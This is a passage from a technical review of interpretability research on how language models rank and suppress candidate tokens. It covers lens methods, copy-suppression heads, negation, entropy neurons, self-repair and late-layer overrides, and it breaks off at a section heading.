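The fact that the ranks settle in order isn't enough to show that the model deliberates over the runners-up, because the same thing happens in a network that has learned nothing and so isn't deciding anything. Lioubashevski and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT2-XL with random weights, and its ranks also tended to settle in order, down to the fourth. The classifier reached 86 percent accuracy on this network, against a chance level of 33 percent.

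Part of the order in which places settle follows from how ranks work. If the second-placed token overtakes the first, both places change at once. Second place can settle before first only if a token from third place or below moves into first while the second-placed token stays second. For first place to settle before second, the second and third tokens only have to swap, which a much smaller change can cause. The order was somewhat stronger in the trained model, so training may add something, but most of the pattern needs no special mechanism.

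Lioubashevski and colleagues also took a state from a position where the leading token had already settled and inserted it at another position that would later settle on the same token. The leading token at the second position then settled at the layer where they inserted the state. A switch would explain that result, but it could also have happened because the inserted state already ranked that token first.

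They also found that when the model's first choice was wrong, the second-ranked token was much more likely to be right if its rank had settled before the last layer. Researchers can therefore use a rejected candidate's path through the layers to help judge its quality, whatever the reason for the order in which ranks settle.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues built their lens from derivatives. If someone nudges the hidden state at position t slightly, the final states at t and at every later position t′ shift a little. A matrix called the Jacobian records these shifts: each entry gives the change in one number of the final state per unit of change in one number of h_l. The Jacobian differs from text to text, so the lens uses its average over positions and over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each:

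J_l = average of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(l,t) over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all texts

T_l(h_l) = J_l h_l

This method estimates which words a state tends to make the model output, now or later, across the range of texts it might be processing. If J_l is the identity matrix, the method becomes the logit lens.

An invented example shows how the three lenses come apart. Suppose a middle-layer state has an entry a, which is 1 if the text is about Italy, and an entry b, which is 1 if the text asks for a currency. The logit of "Italy" is a, and the later layers set the logit of "euro" to 10ab, so "euro" gets a high score only when both entries are 1. One text in a hundred is about Italy and one in a thousand asks for a currency. In a text that does both, leaving normalisation aside, the readouts are:

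| Readout | "Italy" | "euro" |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 1 | 10 |
| Logit lens | 1 | 0 |
| Tuned lens | 1 | 10 |
| Jacobian lens | 1 | 0.11 |

The logit lens gives "euro" a score of 0 because the later layers haven't yet multiplied a by b. The tuned lens can approximate the product 10ab with 10a + 10b − 10, which is wrong only when a and b are both 0, where "euro" is unlikely anyway. It therefore returns the final answer before the model has computed it. The Jacobian lens averages derivatives over all texts. The derivative of 10ab is 10b with respect to a and 10a with respect to b, and these average 0.01 and 0.1, so "euro" scores 0.11. "Italy" stays on top because its effect is the same in every text, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

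In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens produced mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From about 38 to 92 percent of the model's depth, it showed words related to what the model was working on, and in the last few layers it showed the next token. When the model had to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. A high-ranked word in these readouts therefore needn't be a rejected candidate. "Halfway" describes the model's progress, and nothing suggests that it competed to be the next token.

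Actual rivals also appear. When the model silently counted the characters in a 40-character line, "forty" appeared alongside 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". In another test, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens's ranking of ten possible answers correlated strongly with their final logits, and the correlation was stronger in later layers. When they swapped the directions for "soccer" and "rugby" in the hidden states, the answer changed from one to the other.

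Gurnee and colleagues followed two competing readings through the layers, without needing a lens for their main measurement. They fed the model a blend of the embeddings of two country names, in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and measured where the hidden state lay on the line between the states for the two pure names. In early layers, it shifted smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From around 38 percent of the depth, it lay close to one country or the other and jumped between them when the proportions crossed a threshold. The hidden state then in effect represented one reading, with little of the other left along that line, though some could have survived in other directions.

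On all six sets of prompts with known intermediate words, the Jacobian lens recovered more of those words than the other lenses did. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and large on the other four. On questions that need two steps of reasoning, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or tuned lens's direction for the same word.

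#### What the average keeps

It isn't obvious that an average Jacobian should mean anything, because it may resemble none of the Jacobians that went into it. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out what survives the averaging. For a direction v of length one in the hidden state, the strength of the lens's response splits into three factors:

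‖J_l v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a(v), is the average size of the change that a small push along v causes in the final states. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The lag coherence ρ_τ is the share of this effect that remains after averaging over later positions in the same text, and the context coherence ρ_c is the share of the remainder that is left after averaging over different texts. If a push raises the logit of "Rome" by 1 in half of all texts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, ρ_c is zero for that effect, and the lens doesn't show it even though the push changes the logit in every text.

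Ostrow and colleagues checked the theory on four open models, where the lens's main directions scored above random ones on all three factors. They also trained small transformers on artificial sequences with hidden variables whose coherence they could adjust, and the lens picked out these variables in almost exactly the predicted order. The theory suggests that the Jacobian lens is better at finding lasting content, like the topic of a document, than content that changes from word to word. A runner-up for a single position seems closer to the word-to-word kind, so the lens may well miss it unless it stays relevant afterwards.

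#### A failed replication

An independent attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and medium (355 million) measured how highly it and the logit lens ranked the token that the model would go on to predict. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At early layers of the small model, it typically ranked that token in the thousands. More data didn't help, and the code passed two checks, one of which confirmed that the Jacobian lens reduced exactly to the logit lens when J_l was the identity.

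Before the replication, Gurnee and colleagues had reported that their lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which they call "a feature rather than a defect". Their argument is also an answer to the replication's main result, because a lens that shows "Mars" when the model is about to say "red" will score badly on a test that counts only "red". The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

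The defence doesn't cover the replication's tests of predictions one to five tokens further on. A lens built from effects on later outputs might be expected to do better there, but the lens lost those tests too, by a wide margin. However, the replication didn't look for intermediate words or change any hidden states, and the original evidence comes from those experiments. Another group fitted the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B and reproduced several of them. The lens may not be much use in models as small as GPT-2, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how their findings depend on model size.

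Any lens can score well on a ranking test while reading almost nothing from the state, because common tokens are often a good guess. In the replication, the Jacobian lens won at 7 of 11 layers once all but the largest 1 percent of the entries in J_l were set to zero. But its top tokens were commas, spaces and other filler, with only nine different ones across 60 prompts. The tuned lens's first-layer guesses may have the same problem.

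### How much a readout leaves out

A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, while a lens readout usually gets reduced to a handful of words. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured what goes missing. They used three models that take images as well as text and asked them questions like "Is there a blue cylinder in the image? Reply in one word", about computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects. Then they trained linear probes to recover facts about the scene from the full hidden state, from tuned-lens readouts or from the final logits. For the model LLaVA-7B, the probes' accuracy on the object in question, and their average error in counting the other objects, were:

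| Source | Colour | Shape | Material | Size | Error in count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Tuned lens, two answer tokens at every layer | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 1.19 |
| Final logits of the two answer tokens | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1.78 |
| Final logits, two tokens per model layer | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.17 |

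The logits of "yes" and "no", read at every layer of a single pass with the tuned lens, contain a great deal of information about the object. The final logits of these two candidates keep almost none of it beyond the answer.

The last row is more surprising. It uses as many numbers as the tuned-lens row but takes them all from the final layer, by including the logits of several dozen other tokens. The model was unlikely to choose most of these tokens because the question called for a yes or a no, but probes can recover the object's colour from their logits nearly as well as from the full hidden state. Some of this accuracy could come from the question itself, which sometimes names the colour. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore looked separately at properties that the question didn't mention, and the probes recovered these less accurately but still well above chance.

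The scores of rejected tokens can hold a lot of information about the input. Later positions in a standard transformer can't read these scores, but many commercial services return the logits of the top 20 tokens to users. Limiting the probes to those 20 logits lowered their accuracy on colour in LLaVA-7B to at most 0.56, still far above the chance level of 0.12.

### Reading a word and using it

None of these measurements shows that a model uses what a lens or a probe finds. Fedzechkina and colleagues say this about their own probes. Even the Jacobian lens, which is built from causal effects, averages them over other texts, so the effect in the text at hand may be quite different.

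Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten directions that the Jacobian lens ranked highest at each position, over a band of middle layers. With the widest band, accuracy on questions that need two steps of reasoning fell to nearly zero. But the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice exam questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and finding an answer in a given passage. The lens returns a list of words in all these tasks, and the list doesn't show whether the model needs those directions for the task.

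The opposite also happens. In another experiment, the model read a passage that called for an adjective next. When the model was asked beforehand what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the readouts. When it was asked only what the next word would be, "adjective" never appeared, but the model still produced an adjective. It must have used the information in a form that the lens doesn't pick up.

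A lens also cannot show whether a rejected candidate affects later decoding steps, because it reads a single state at a single position. If it ranks "Italy" second where the model went on to choose "Rome", the readout would be the same whether or not any later position used "Italy".

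## Attention heads and neurons that lower a candidate

A lens decodes the sum of the layers' outputs so far, so it can show that a candidate became less likely between two layers, but not which component caused the drop. To find the component, researchers either split the final logits into one contribution per component or remove a component and measure how the output changes.

The first method is called *direct logit attribution*. Let c be the vector that one head or MLP added at the last position, and let s be the number by which the final normalisation divides the state. With the normalisation's learned factors absorbed into the vocabulary vectors, the component's contribution to the gap between "Rome" and "Italy" is

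contribution of c = (w_Rome − w_Italy) · c / s

A negative value means that the component favours "Italy". The method treats s as a constant and counts only what a component writes directly, not what later components do with its output. Ablation captures both effects, but the remaining components may change their output in response to the removal, and the result includes that change too.

### Copy suppression

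A text that has used a word once is likely to use it again, so models learn to copy. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 Small predict a second "love". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, traced how one attention head, L10H7, counters this prediction. The name means head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero, so the head sits in the eleventh of twelve layers. At the position of "and", it works as follows:

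1. The residual stream already contains a prediction of "love", which earlier components copied from the text.
2. The head's query matrix turns this prediction into a query that matches the key at the position of "love", so the head attends to that word.
3. The head's value and output matrices turn what it reads there into a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

The probability of "war" then rises, even if its own logit stays the same.

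Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights alone. Let e_t stand for the embedding of token t after the model's first MLP has processed it. If the head attends only to t, it changes the logit of each token v by an amount proportional to

w_v · W_O W_V e_t

A head that suppresses whatever it attends to should lower the attended token, t, more than any other. For 84.7 percent of the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the attended token was among the ten that the head lowered most. McDougall and colleagues then used w_t, the direction that predicts t, as the query and compared it with the keys of all tokens. For 95.7 percent of tokens, the best match was the token's own key.

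When the researchers used e_t as the query, the token matched itself much less reliably, which suggests that the head responds specifically to predictions. This check was needed because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a head that simply matches similar vectors might also produce the second result.

Both calculations use idealised inputs. In real text, where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it lowered most in 78 percent of cases. To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this mechanism explains, McDougall and colleagues stripped the head down. They kept only the part of its output that directly lowers an attended token, and only for the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They replaced the rest with averages and compared the resulting next-token distributions with the original:

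share explained = 1 − (average divergence with the stripped head) / (average divergence with the head's direct output averaged out)

The share was 76.9 percent across a large sample of web text. This is unusually thorough evidence for a single component, because most such studies examine a head on one narrow task.

The mechanism applies only to words already in the text. L10H7 can't lower "Rome" in this way after "The Colosseum is in", because there is no earlier "Rome" to attend to. The head also acts so late that, at the position of "and", only the twelfth layer computes its keys and values after the head lowers "love". The keys and values cached by earlier layers may therefore contain the prediction at full strength, though the study didn't test whether later positions use it.

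GPT-2 Small is old and tiny by current standards. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs of copy suppression in the Pythia models, but they didn't work out the mechanism there.

### Copying comes first in training

McDougall and colleagues suggest that training may produce heads that work against earlier ones because such heads undo naive copying, reduce overconfidence, or offset a side effect of sharing one matrix between embedding and unembedding. They proposed testing the copying explanation by checking when these heads form, using copies of a model saved at different points in training.

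Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, ran experiments of this kind on Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Their prompts resembled "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Early in training, all three models preferred "John" for a time. At step 2,000, the 160M model chose correctly between the two names only 32 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance, although its loss on ordinary text was falling.

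By this stage, some heads were copying the repeated name to the output. Replacing their outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name moved all three models towards "Mary". When the researchers swapped in another name's value vectors at the first "John", the heads began to favour that name, which is good evidence that they were copying.

The head that most strongly supports the right answer in the finished model was almost inactive at this point. In the 160M model it developed like this:

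| Training step | Attention to the second "John" | Output along the direction for "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.22 |

Dahiya and Blondin then copied this head's weights from the finished model into the step-2,000 model and changed nothing else. The logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" rose from −0.75 to 0.85, which is 35 percent of the way to its value in the finished model. The same transplant moved it 68 percent of the way in the 410M model and 41 percent in the 1B model. The early models therefore already supplied inputs that a working suppression head could use.

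This order fits the idea that suppression develops to undo copying, but it could also come from the training data. Separating the two explanations would require changing how copying develops and seeing whether suppression changes too. In two separately trained GPT-2 models, the suppressing heads also became important late. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo model showed a related reversal, but Dahiya and Blondin didn't establish that it had the same cause.

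### Negation in larger models

Negated questions can test suppression in larger models. To answer "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model must avoid "Madrid". Copy suppression can't lower that word's probability because the word isn't in the prompt.

Models often fail this test. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that eight models answered correctly and added a negation. The models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 percent of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40 percent.

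To see what happens when negation works, Yoon and colleagues studied successful cases in Gemma 3-12B, an open model from Google. They picked the five heads whose attention changed most when the question became negative. They then ran the negated question with these heads' outputs restored to their values from the plain question. Let g be the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the original one. The measure was

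shift = (g_negated − g_restored) / (g_negated − g_plain)

so 100 percent would mean a full return to the preference under the plain question. Restoring the five heads gave a shift of 21.4 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for random heads from the same layers. Restoring 256 selected MLP neurons gave 24.7 percent, and restoring both sets gave 35.2 percent.

These heads don't all work like L10H7. One of them, L31H13, normally attends to words such as "Spain" and adds support for "Madrid". In successful negations, its attention to those words fell from 36.3 to 8.6 percent, and it mostly stopped supporting the original answer rather than writing against it. Restoring only what this head reads from those words produced a shift of only 0.8 percent, so the result for the five heads depends mainly on other contributions. Another of the five, L25H8, supports a whole category of answers. Removing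 its output from the negated run made the original answer more likely.

The traces a rejected candidate can leave depend on whether a head lowers an existing prediction or retrieves the candidate less in the first place. L10H7 acts on a prediction of "love" already in the residual stream, where earlier layers may have cached it. If a head merely retrieves "Madrid" less, there is less of "Madrid" to detect with a lens or use at a later position. "Madrid" has less support than in the plain question, but it may not have been the top candidate at any layer of the negated run.

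The result is less clear in other models. In Gemma 3-4B, restoring five heads gave a 29.5 percent shift, but restoring random heads gave a 12.0 percent shift. Yoon and colleagues also removed the average change that negation makes to the hidden state. This moved the preference back by 32 percent in Gemma 3-12B and 21 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 5 percent in Qwen3.5-9B.

A model could also handle negation by building the new answer directly, which Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call construction. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, they compared construction with suppression in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They applied the logit lens to the outputs of middle attention layers on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A separate language model then judged the tokens that each output raised or lowered most. In more than 80 percent of examples, at least one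 raised token fitted the negated phrase, as "solid" fits "not gas". In more than 30 percent, at least one lowered token matched the concept being negated.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that construction plays the larger part. Their comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", which makes a match for the negated phrase easier to find. The counts also don't measure how strongly each token rises or falls. But Yoon and colleagues also found construction. In Gemma 3-12B, some neurons promote particular answers within the right category, and tend to promote similar answers whatever the original answer was. If the alternative a model most tends to promote is the original answer, the model is especially likely to repeat it.

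Later attention layers can also counteract negation. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer to the wrong one on 95.2 percent of plain prompts but only 50.5 percent of negated ones. When they let the later attention layers attend only to the first token and the current one, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 67.8 percent. Some of these layers had been promoting words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". A candidate that middle layers lower may therefore rise again in later layers.

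### Neurons that change confidence

Direct logit attribution treats the normalisation as constant, so it misses components that lower a candidate's probability by changing it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies *entropy neurons*, which are neurons in the last MLP that have large output vectors but almost no direct effect on any logit. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions to almost zero, and entropy neurons write almost entirely along those directions.

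Their output makes the final vector longer, so the normalisation divides it by a larger number. If a neuron adds a vector that is perpendicular to the rest of the state and r times as long, every logit shrinks by the factor

1 / √(1 + r²)

With r = √3, or about 1.7, every logit halves, so the distribution flattens but the ranking stays the same.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing neurons at their average activation, once letting the normalisation's divisor change and once holding it constant. For 100 random neurons, the effect on the model's loss was about the same both times. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor constant removed much of the effect. They found entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Gemma and LLaMA families.

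When GPT-2 Small processes the same 100 tokens twice, it becomes very confident about the second copy. One entropy neuron counteracts this by making lower-ranked candidates more probable, without indicating which of them is correct. When researchers capped the neuron's activation at its average on the first copy, the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, fell by up to 70 percent. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly raises the loss when the model's top prediction is right and reduces it when the model is confidently wrong.

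A second group, *token-frequency neurons*, changes each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text, which can change the ranking. Suppose "the" is 100 times as common as "Rome", and a neuron lowers logits by 0.2 for each unit of log frequency. The logit of "the" then falls by 0.2 × ln 100, or about 0.92, relative to "Rome", whatever the sentence is about.

One such neuron in Pythia-410M lowers common tokens and raises rare ones. This brings the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur. A common candidate can therefore lose probability even if no component lowers it for fitting the sentence poorly.

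### Self-repair

When researchers remove a component, later components often make up for part of the loss. Copy suppression causes some of this *self-repair*. McDougall and colleagues measured it in GPT-2 Small with the same kind of naming task that Dahiya and Blondin later used. Three heads copy the right name to the output. Two suppressing heads, L10H7 and L11H10, then lower that name's logit, but not enough to change the model's answer.

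Suppose, with invented numbers, that the copying heads add 3 to the right name's logit and the suppressing heads subtract 1, for a net increase of 2. Removing the copying heads takes away the 3 and also the prediction that the suppressing heads respond to, so they stop subtracting 1. The logit falls by 2 instead of 3, and an ablation study would underestimate the copying heads' contribution.

To measure each later head's share of the repair, McDougall and colleagues compared its direct contribution to the gap between the two names before the removal, x, and after it, y:

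share of head c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)

The two suppressing heads accounted for 39 percent. This figure comes from one task in one small model.

Much of the rest came from *backup heads*, which normally attend less to a name when the copying heads already predict it. Once that prediction is gone, they attend to the name more and copy it themselves. Most of them hardly reacted when the researchers removed only the name's vocabulary direction from their input, so they must respond to something else in the copying heads' output.

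### Layers that oppose the layer before

Self-repair appears when a researcher damages the model, but Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a kind of compensation in ordinary runs. They took the total update that each layer's attention and MLP add to the residual stream and computed the cosine similarity between every two layers' updates, averaged over about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. A cosine of 1 means that two updates point in the same direction, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they are opposite.

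In five of the seven model families tested (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers tended to oppose each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 and some pairs reaching −0.4. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. Layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or mildly aligned. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lacked the pattern, so it is not simply copy suppression.

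Chance can't explain cosines as low as −0.2. Cosines between random vectors with 4,096 entries, the size of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, have a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Actual updates use fewer directions, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared neighbouring layers' updates taken from different tokens. The average cosine was close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.2 is six standard deviations below that average.

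The average effect is still modest. If two updates are equally long and their cosine is −0.2, the second cancels a fifth of the first. The component that cancels it accounts for only 4 percent (0.2²) of the second update's squared length.

Patrawala and colleagues then looked at when and where the opposition occurs:

- It develops during pretraining. OLMo 7B showed no consistent pattern 5 percent of the way through, but the pattern had appeared by 21 percent and then strengthened.
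- It varies by token. In Llama-3.1-8B, they counted the neighbouring pairs with a cosine below −0.1. A line break averaged 12.4 such pairs and "sustainability" 7.6, while the marker that opens a text had none.
- It increases with context, by roughly one pair for every additional 1,000 tokens.
- MLPs do most of it. Their outputs oppose those of the preceding MLP and attention, whereas the outputs of different attention layers tend to align.

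The token results suggest a link with context, since the meaning of a digit or a punctuation mark depends heavily on the surrounding text.

To test whether a layer responds directly to the previous layer's update, or whether the two oppose each other because both respond to something earlier, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied one layer's update by factors from 0 to 2 before passing it to the next layer. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the factor over this range, but began to weaken at much larger factors. When they removed the update completely, the next layer's own update often pointed in the missing update's direction, especially early in the network. This resembles self-repair, although a model is never in such a state in normal use.

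They also asked whether the next layer shrinks the whole update evenly. Let J be the Jacobian of the next layer's update with respect to its input. For a direction v of length one, the response along that direction is

λ = v · J v

The layer cancels a small push along v if λ is −1, leaves it unchanged if λ is 0, and adds to it if λ is positive. Patrawala and colleagues used the eigenvectors of (J + Jᵀ)/2 as directions and kept the 50 along which the previous layer's update was largest, which together accounted for at least 15 percent of the update's variance. In 50 cases with opposition, λ clustered around −1 and +0.5, so the next layer cancelled some parts of the update and strengthened others. In 50 cases without opposition, λ clustered around 0.

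Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. While processing the last part of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. They didn't test this hypothesis. They measured directions in the residual stream, but didn't show that the cancelled directions represent rejected words or meanings.

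The cancelled content may not be lost. Suppose that for an input v, the next layer writes −v + u, where u is perpendicular to v. Then λ is −1, as it is for a rejection, but the information has only moved to a new direction. This test therefore can't distinguish a layer that re-encodes its input from one that rejects part of it.

If the hypothesis is right, rejected proposals leave very little in the key-value cache. When layer 10 adds a proposal and layer 11 cancels it, only layer 11 computes its keys and values from a state that contains the full proposal, which is gone by layer 12. L10H7, by contrast, lowers a prediction that may have built up over several layers.

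### Compensation without an error signal

L10H7 responds to a prediction of a word that is already in the text, whether that word is right or wrong. It lowers "love" after "All's fair in love and", where "love" is wrong, and it lowers the right answer in the naming task. Calling any of this error correction suggests that the model treats wrong candidates differently from right ones, but nothing in the condition L10H7 responds to represents an error.

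There is still a case for the name. L10H7 reduces GPT-2 Small's average loss, so it helps on balance. It may correct a general tendency to copy too much, and entropy neurons may do the same for overconfidence. This kind of correction needs no information about whether the current prediction is wrong, just as someone who knows that a scale reads two kilos too high can subtract two from every reading without checking each one.

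Self-repair doesn't require a mechanism that detects damage. After an ablation, the suppressing heads stop lowering the name because the prediction that triggers them is gone. They also wouldn't lower the name if the text had never given the model a reason to predict it.

A direct test of whether the suppressing head uses information about correctness would compare right and wrong candidates that appear in the text and score equally well before the head acts. If the head lowered the wrong ones more, it would have to be using some such information. McDougall and colleagues leave open how strongly L10H7 acts in different contexts. The negation results give little reason to expect sensitivity to correctness, because models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, which is when rejecting it would have required the strongest suppression.

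## Answers that lead in the middle layers and lose at the end

When researchers know the right answer to a question, they can compare it with competing answers at each layer and see where it gains or loses probability. In such experiments, late layers seem to override some right answers and correct some wrong ones. Both findings depend heavily on how the researchers decode predictions from the middle layers, and interventions support only some of the results.

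### Letter counting

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to complete prompts like "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models did little better than guessing. The smaller Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while Llama-3.2-3B gave the three answers about equally often, whatever the word.

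Linear probes did much better. Datta and colleagues trained one probe for each letter and tested it on new words. The probes gave the right count more than 80 percent of the time in most layers when applied to the last token of the word. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy stayed below 80 percent at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to predict the answer.

Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right count and that a few late components then suppress it. The probes don't establish the first claim. Each probe counts one fixed letter, and hidden states evidently contain information about spelling, since probes on single tokens passed 90 percent in early layers. A probe for "i" could add up that information itself, even if the model never did. One could check this by applying the probe for "i" when the prompt asks about "t". If it counted the i's equally well, its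 success would not be evidence that the model had counted the letter it was asked about.

For the second part, they applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that each model had answered wrongly, and tracked this gap:

gap = P(model's answer) − P(right answer)

The late components widened it by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Component | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last layer's MLP | negligible | 4 |
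| Last layer's attention | 0.2 | 9 |
| Last layer's MLP | 7.5 | 8 |

The paper's abstract attributes the suppression to the MLPs of the last two layers and sometimes to the last layer's attention heads. That description fits Qwen2.5-3B, but in Llama-3.2-3B almost all of the effect comes from the last MLP.

The gap can also widen without any suppression. Suppose the right answer is 2 and the model answers 1. If the last MLP raises the probability of 1 from 0.40 to 0.50 and lowers that of 3 by the same amount, the gap grows by 10 points although the probability of 2 hasn't changed. The chosen prompts are also all ones the model got wrong, so the gap has to be positive at the output but can be zero or negative earlier. It would therefore tend to widen in the last layers even if they only added noise, which is a real possibility for a model that answers almost at random.

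Activation patching gives the claim weak support. In Qwen2.5-3B, the right answer's lead shrank when the researchers replaced the output of one last-layer head with its output from a run with that answer. A head that lowers whatever the model is predicting, like L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, would have the same effect. The researchers also patched only on prompts where the model favoured the right answer, so they didn't test the failures they set out to explain.

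### When a default answer wins

A model that always answers 1 may have a bias toward 1 that outweighs what it has computed about the word. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured such a bias in a logic task. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, but the model answered YES every time.

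The AUC is the chance that a random valid conclusion gets a higher score than a random invalid one, and guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe on the hidden states reached an AUC of 0.964. The model's logit for YES minus its logit for NO reached 0.887, so most of the information was also in the next-token distribution, readable by anyone with access to the logits.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit of YES exceeds that of NO by 5 for valid conclusions and by 3 for invalid ones. The model always answers YES, but subtracting 4 from the difference makes every answer right. When Villuri and colleagues fitted one such constant, accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent on forms of argument they hadn't used to fit it. Adding four worked examples to the prompt moved the average difference almost to zero and raised accuracy to 82 percent.

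On this account, "NO" loses to a fixed preference that has nothing to do with the question, so no late component has to suppress it. The account also explains more in larger models. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the logits' AUC. The same check would work for letter counting. If the logit of "2" relative to "1" is higher for words that contain the letter twice, the count has reached the output but the default has outweighed it.

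The probe detected plausibility as well as logic. A probe still reached an AUC of 0.817 with the premises deleted, presumably because some false conclusions sound odd. When the false conclusions only swapped who did what, deleting the premises cut the AUC from 0.915 to 0.592, so the hidden states contained some information about whether the conclusion followed from the premises. Villuri and colleagues changed prompts and thresholds but didn't alter any hidden states.

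### Misleading examples

In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) asked six models of up to 8 billion parameters to label descriptions of dogs. Each prompt began with eight short descriptions of animals, each labelled "dog" or "cat". When all eight were labelled "cat", the models labelled between 0 and 12 percent of the dog descriptions correctly, compared with 51 to 86 percent when the labels were balanced.

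Liu then applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. At layers 9 to 11, the lens ranked "dog" above "cat" in about 100 percent of cases, whichever labels the examples had. With misleading labels, that share fell to 0 percent by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer in its middle layers and then overrides it.

However, every item in this test had "dog" as its answer, so a lens biased towards "dog" at those layers would also score 100 percent. Liu replies that any bias cancels because the same lens was used on both kinds of prompt. That works for a difference between the two conditions, but the key result here is that both reached 100 percent, which a constant bias would also produce. With balanced labels, the score also fell, to 49 percent at the output, about what guessing would give. Running the lens on descriptions of cats, with "dog" as the misleading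 label, would show whether the middle layers follow the description.

Liu's patching results don't depend on the lens. For each question, Liu copied the attention outputs at the last position from a run with balanced labels into the run with misleading ones, and measured

recovery = (P_patched − P_misleading) / (P_balanced − P_misleading)

where P is the probability of "dog". In Pythia-1B, patching three layers raised it from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 with balanced labels, and Liu puts the recovery at 98.4 percent. In Llama-3.2-1B, patching five layers recovered 89.2 percent.

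This is good evidence that the misleading labels act through attention in those layers. It doesn't show that a right answer had formed first, because the copied outputs come from a run whose examples included "dog" as a label and may have added support for "dog". Three of the five layers in Llama-3.2-1B are 7, 9 and 10, so some of the labels' effect enters before the override the lens shows. In Pythia-1B, removing the heads that most directly favoured the misleading label didn't restore the right answer, so other components can produce the same effect.

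Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) had traced a similar reversal to late heads that copy a misleading label from the examples. To test whether copying one label is enough to explain the effect, Liu replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". Four models gave these words a combined 42 to 67 percent of the probability, and gave the right answer, "dog", less than 0.2 percent. The right answer can therefore lose without any single strong rival, apparently because it isn't among the labels in the examples.

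*Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) counts how many attention heads in each layer favour each option in a multiple-choice question, based on how well a head's query matches the option's key. In a 7-billion-parameter model, when the final answer was right, 22 of the 28 heads favoured it in a layer about 82 percent of the way through the model. When the answer was wrong, later layers had overwritten some correct choices from the middle layers, but the clearest sign of an error was that the late heads did not favour the same option.

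### Wrong answers that late layers correct

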